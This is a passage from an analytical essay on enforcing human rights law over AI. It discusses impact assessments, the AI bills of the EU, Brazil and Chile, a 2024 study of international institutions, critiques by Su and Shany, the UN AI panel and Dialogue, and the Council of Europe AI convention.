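Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte of CELE, an Argentine research centre, doubts that company assessments can achieve much. In CELE's *The Bleak Future of Human Rights Impact Assessments in the Technology Sector*, he writes that the UN model is voluntary because states failed for decades to agree on a binding treaty for corporations. A company that does a poor assessment risks little more than embarrassment. Latin America also faces a harder task because most of its large internet companies are based elsewhere.

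This supports Canales's demand for legislation, but Álvarez Ugarte is also wary of what happens when such duties become law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to assess and reduce risks, with heavy fines for failure. Drawing on the legal scholar Daphne Keller, he expects company lawyers to absorb the human rights teams. Lawyers tend to do more than the rules require, which is mostly harmless with personal data but dangerous with speech, because a cautious platform removes lawful posts. He also thinks the Act's focus on risk sidelines rights.

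Canales's second principle is open to the same criticism. Her safeguards (public findings, participation and outside oversight) would make it harder to treat an assessment as a formality, but they would not stop a platform from deleting too much. The danger is smaller for a welfare ministry, because an overcautious one would mostly collect less data or review more decisions by hand. Compulsory assessment could still lead it to delay useful help.

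At the 2025 IGF session, a participant who had helped develop an AI assessment tool for South Korea's national human rights commission said the tool was useful but few organisations used it, mainly because no law required them to. The country's new AI law only asks for an effort to carry out such assessments. One company panellist said many companies supported compulsory assessments for high-risk uses. This concession is limited, because its effect depends largely on which uses count as high-risk.

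Jhalak Kakkar, who works on technology law in India, suggested that the lack of enforcement might have value, since companies may be more willing to examine themselves if a bad result has no consequences. Legislators could partly address this concern by penalising a company for failing to assess itself or for hiding what it found, but not for reporting a problem honestly. They would still have to act when a company reported a serious problem and did nothing about it.

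### Brazil, Chile and the European Union

Brazil has come closest to writing Canales's list into a bill. According to a 2024 Senate report, bill 2338 of 2023 largely used the jurists' draft. The jurists heard from many people besides Canales, so the overlap with her list does not show that she influenced the draft. The amended text, which the Senate passed in December 2024, requires algorithmic impact assessments for high-risk systems, gives people affected by those systems rights to an explanation and to human review, and prohibits some uses. It also restricts police use of live facial recognition, but with exceptions, and Canales would want stricter limits.

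In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil supported the final Senate report on Brazil's AI bill as a balance between innovation and rights, but regretted that it had weakened protection for workers. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee held hearings from 20 May to 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). If the deputies amend the text, it has to return to the Senate.

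Chile's government introduced its own AI bill in May 2024. Like the deputies' bill, it bans systems of unacceptable risk. It requires operators of high-risk systems to manage risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. These duties meet several of Canales's demands on safety and transparency, but they do not include the participatory human rights assessment she listed first. Chile has made more progress on data protection. A law published in December 2024 creates the independent agency whose absence she had criticised, and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

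Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it may do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database, though entries on policing and migration are closed to the public.

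Article 27 therefore meets Canales's demand for a binding assessment before use, and the Act also bans practices such as social scoring. But the article does not require anyone to consult the people affected or prohibit use after a bad result. The Act lets people complain to an authority and, for many high-risk decisions, ask for an explanation, but gives them no right to compensation. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The assessment requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

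## Who could enforce human rights law on AI

An AI statute helps only people whose state has passed and applies it. Everyone else has to rely on international institutions. In 2024, Canales examined how well these institutions work.

### The 2024 study

In December 2023, an advisory board to the UN Secretary-General published an interim report on governing AI. It named existing institutions, such as those for nuclear energy and finance, as possible models, but did not assess how well they worked or how they affected human rights. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) tried to assess both in *AI Global Governance*, a draft study for Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

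They chose seventeen institutions that the board or academic authors had already discussed. Sixteen exist, from the physics laboratory CERN to the World Trade Organization. The seventeenth, a UN advisory service on human rights and digital technology, was only a proposal. For each existing institution, they asked which rights it helps or harms, what it publishes, who pays for it, who can take part and whether people it affects can complain.

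They relied mostly on public documents, press reports and civil society publications, with a few interviews, and they state that the study is not a full human rights impact assessment. Both organisations campaign for civil society's access to international bodies, and the study gives such access a lot of weight.

### What four of the institutions can do

The UN treaty bodies are committees of experts that monitor the human rights treaties. The study covers the two committees for the 1966 covenants. These committees review states' reports, consider individual complaints and publish guidance on what the rights mean. Canales and her co-authors praise them for giving civil society regular and predictable chances to take part. But states often fail to comply, complaints pile up and money is short. States also nominate the experts, and critics accuse the states of trading votes.

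Suppose a welfare office refuses a woman a benefit because of a score that discriminates against her ethnic group, and the national courts side with the office. If her state accepts individual complaints, she can go to the Human Rights Committee, which may eventually find a violation and ask the state to compensate her, but it cannot make the state pay. She cannot use this procedure against the company that built the scoring system.

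In the Universal Periodic Review, states examine one another's whole human rights record every few years. Civil society can contribute, but the process is slow and expensive, and governments can ignore the recommendations. The rules allow discussion of "persistent non-cooperation", but nobody has defined the term.

Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises run offices called National Contact Points, which take complaints about companies and try to resolve them without a court. They have handled more than 500 cases since 2000, roughly twenty a year worldwide. Some are slow or little known, and the offices differ in how they treat cases. The authors recommend that any UN version of this system have stronger enforcement "beyond voluntary means".

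The UK AI Safety Institute evaluates advanced AI models, and the authors class it as a body for monitoring risk. It was only months old when they wrote. They liked its commitment to report disagreement among experts, and thought it could act as a trusted intermediary for companies' confidential information. But it had not explicitly committed to measuring risks against human rights, and they feared that other rights would be neglected in favour of safety and security. The British government has since renamed it the AI Security Institute, which does not ease that fear.

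### Four conditions for enforcement

Canales and her co-authors conclude that reporting by states is unlikely to produce accountability on its own. They want any UN enforcement of AI rules to include agreed norms, a compliance review that involves more than governments, penalties for non-compliance, and redress. The treaty bodies have the norms and the review, but no penalties and only weak redress. The Universal Periodic Review offers no redress to individuals.

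Penalties are the hardest of the four to get right. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, puts real pressure on countries and banks. Banks have responded by refusing customers and regions they consider risky, including civil society groups. The authors advise against using the Task Force as a model, and they also reject SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, which has cut off banks to comply with sanctions. Among the institutions they studied, those designed to protect rights have little power to enforce them, and some of the more powerful ones have damaged rights. The authors support proposals for sanctions on states that keep ignoring World Trade Organization rulings, but doubt that the organization's dispute procedure would suit AI.

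The study leaves out the regional human rights courts, which come closer to meeting the four conditions than any UN body it covers. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights can order a state to compensate a victim or change a law, and Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia all accept its jurisdiction. Its judgments are binding, though states do not always obey them. The omission follows from the study's choice of sample, and it matters for an argument that began with Latin American welfare offices and prosecutors.

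### Why accountability comes last

The advisory board had listed seven functions for international AI governance. Canales and her co-authors reduce them to four, in this order:

1. Scanning for developments, building scientific consensus and monitoring risks.
2. Coordinating legal and technical standards grounded in human rights.
3. Cooperating on access to knowledge, data and infrastructure.
4. Accountability, including rapid response, enforcement and remedy.

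Access comes third because spreading AI systems before there are agreed standards and ways to monitor their risks could also spread harm. Accountability comes last mainly because states do not yet agree on it. The authors also think that the UN is best at exchanging information and building consensus, and that it should not duplicate enforcement already under way elsewhere. They insist that accountability is just as urgent, even though it comes later.

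This order is compatible with demanding binding national law. The study calls for overlapping national, regional and international enforcement, with the UN supporting national regulators. It does not suggest that parliaments should wait to pass such laws.

The study's approach fits less well with Canales's reasons for wanting binding law. In 2020 she argued that rights lose their effect without rules to enforce them, but the study accepts the lack of such rules at the international level and sets no test for when enforcement should begin. A government that opposes enforcement can therefore delay it indefinitely by withholding its agreement. The delay most harms people in countries whose own courts will not help them.

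The appeal to consensus is also awkward. Canales prefers human rights law to ethics partly because states have already agreed on it, yet here a lack of agreement is the reason to postpone enforcing it. Both claims can be true, because a government may recognise a right and still refuse to let anyone penalise it for violating that right. But then the consensus she relies on is about what the rights are and includes little about who may enforce them.

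### Su's doubts

The legal scholar Anna Su thinks national law informed by human rights is better than corporate ethics, so she shares Canales's starting point. But in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, Su (2022) argues that human rights law can do less than its supporters expect.

Su first questions how effective human rights law would be. Apart from the power to stigmatise, she writes, "international enforcement is nonexistent", though regional systems such as Europe's may do better. Her examples of success come from national courts. In Arkansas, a court stopped the state from using an algorithm that had drastically cut care for severely disabled people. In Britain, a court ruled that police use of facial recognition had violated human rights and data protection law. She sees no clear legal remedy for Uighurs whom the Chinese authorities monitor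 with the same kind of technology. The 2024 study concedes nearly all of this, and its account of the treaty bodies adds detail to her case.

Su also doubts that human rights law can bring about structural change, because it focuses on redress for individuals. She cites research finding that lawsuits over social rights in the global South have tended to benefit middle- and upper-class people more than the poor. But she also gives a counterexample, in which Canadian privacy regulators looked beyond harm to particular individuals and treated Clearview AI's facial recognition as mass surveillance of the population.

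Canales conceded in 2020 that human rights law is not enough for social justice. The 2024 study comes close to this point when it notes that some collective harms, such as the erosion of democracy, are hard to trace to any one AI system. It also calls for closer scrutiny of companies that dominate the world market. But it treats these as problems of institutional design and does not question human rights law itself.

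Su's third worry, co-optation, is the one the study hardly addresses. She fears that companies will turn human rights into a routine of indicators and audits, then use the paperwork to defend themselves against people they have harmed. Facebook commissioned an impact assessment of its operations in Myanmar after UN investigators found that the company had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred of the Rohingya. The researchers Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal later concluded that the assessment had not adequately covered the most important effects. They still thought such assessments were worth doing if done better.

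The study, by contrast, suggests that an international body could help standardise impact assessments. Common methods would make a poor assessment easier to spot, but would also give companies a fixed checklist. Su adds that the debate over assessments often skips the question of whether anyone should build a system at all. Canales's later framework for digital infrastructure includes that question but gives nobody the power to enforce the answer.

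### Shany's case for soft law

Many people expected human rights institutions to steer AI policy and find ways to hold technology companies to account. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Yuval Shany (2025), a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, finds these expectations "largely unmet". No detailed and widely supported plan exists for applying human rights law to AI. Complaints by individual victims also work badly, because the harm is often dispersed and hard to see.

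He proposes a new bill of rights covering access to AI, privacy, bias, transparency, manipulation, human decision-making and accountability. Some of its provisions would only make existing rights more precise, but he thinks others would have to create new rights. Current law requires transparency in certain settings, such as a fair trial, but contains no general right to it, least of all against private companies.

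The 2024 study disagrees, arguing that the UN would not be "starting from zero" because human rights bodies have already produced much guidance. Canales has also warned that looking for alternatives may suggest that the existing framework is inadequate. Shany says many human rights advocates share this fear, but he considers the gaps too large to leave unaddressed. Canales accepts tailored obligations where existing law falls short, so she and Shany differ mostly over how often it does.

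Shany recommends soft law for now. Most experts he consulted thought a global treaty unlikely, given international tensions and the US government's hostility to AI regulation, and expected any treaty to be weak. He points out that the Universal Declaration began as soft law and led to the 1966 covenants, and that the UN Guiding Principles have influenced an EU directive on due diligence. However, the covenants took 18 years to agree and another ten to enter into force, and efforts to turn the Guiding Principles into a treaty have so far failed.

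The study makes a similar concession by putting coordination before enforcement. For Canales, though, soft law would have the same enforcement problem as ethics principles, even if its content came from human rights.

### The UN panel and Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Global Partners Digital followed the talks on the details. Its statement *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published in June without a named author, objected to the latest draft. An earlier draft had proposed an independent committee to help select the panel's members. The new draft gave states more control, confined other participants to a single plenary segment and covered only non-military AI. It also lacked clear links to the UN human rights office and the Universal Periodic Review.

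The organisation demanded a wider role for non-state groups in choosing the panel, a dialogue open to all of them, and stronger links with UN human rights bodies. It also wanted the dialogue to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes", which would protect civil society's participation. A forum designed this way is a good place to build support for binding rules, but a poor place to adopt them, because treaties are negotiated by states.

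The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, rejected the draft for other reasons. It wanted governments to take the lead and developing countries to get more help writing their own AI policies and laws. Canales has long criticised the exclusion of the global South from AI governance, but in this case many governments there opposed the wider participation that her organisation wanted.

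The General Assembly set up both the panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data reports. According to Tech Policy Press, the panel reviews existing research every year and presents its findings to the Assembly and the Dialogue. This work matches the first function in the 2024 study, and the Dialogue serves the second. Neither body can penalise a state or award compensation. The UN has therefore started roughly where Canales and her co-authors advised, though nothing shows that their study influenced the decision.

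In May 2026 the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), which includes Global Partners Digital and Derechos Digitales, told the UN what it wanted from the first Dialogue: a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality, recommendations on which uses of AI to prohibit, guidelines on human rights due diligence, and standards for putting moratoriums into practice. The 2024 study had expressed hope that the Global Digital Compact would specify prohibited uses, and the coalition was still asking for this two years later.

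The coalition also criticised the "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" at earlier AI summits. It wanted attention to harms that people already suffer, such as exploitation in data labelling and online violence against women, instead of "hypothetical future risks". The complaint about neglected harms is fair, but the contrast with future risks is a poor one for advocates of human rights law, because the right to life covers reasonably foreseeable threats. The 2024 study lists easier access to weapons of mass destruction among the risks to rights. The coalition's own submission cites the work of national AI safety institutes and recommends precaution, which only makes sense for harm that has not yet happened.

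*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, reports that the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. It compares the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. These statements are only a rough guide to what governments will accept, since Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which is explicitly about human rights.

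The scholars agreed most on universal access to AI technology. In the 2024 study, access came third, after risk monitoring and standards, but many governments would evidently prefer to start with it. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants also wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. Canales would welcome that, but implementation can mean either a training programme or a law. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

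The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Canales returned to the subject on 2 October 2026 in *Finding a North Star for UN AI Governance*, a post for Global Partners Digital. She opens by arguing that AI's effect on human rights should be chosen rather than left to chance, and that the key question is who makes the choices.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, which set up the European Court of Human Rights, produced the only binding international treaty devoted to AI and human rights. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include non-European countries such as Canada and Japan. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

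A signature alone does not bind a state to the convention. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member state and so does not count towards the three. In late June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still gave no date for the convention's entry into force for the EU.

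Like the older human rights treaties, the convention places the duty on states, not on companies. States must apply it in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so it would cover a firm that scores welfare claimants for a ministry. They must also address the risks from other private activity, such as a bank's own credit scoring. For that activity, a state may apply the convention's obligations to companies or take other measures, and it must declare which. The EU made its declaration when it ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

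Some of the experts Shany consulted think the convention shows how diluted a global treaty would be. Measured against the study's four conditions, it supplies agreed norms and requires states to report on their compliance. It also requires them to provide domestic remedies, but it sets no penalties for states that fail to do so and gives individuals no international body to complain to. Someone in a Council of Europe state can still take her government to the European Court of Human Rights over an AI system, but only under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950.
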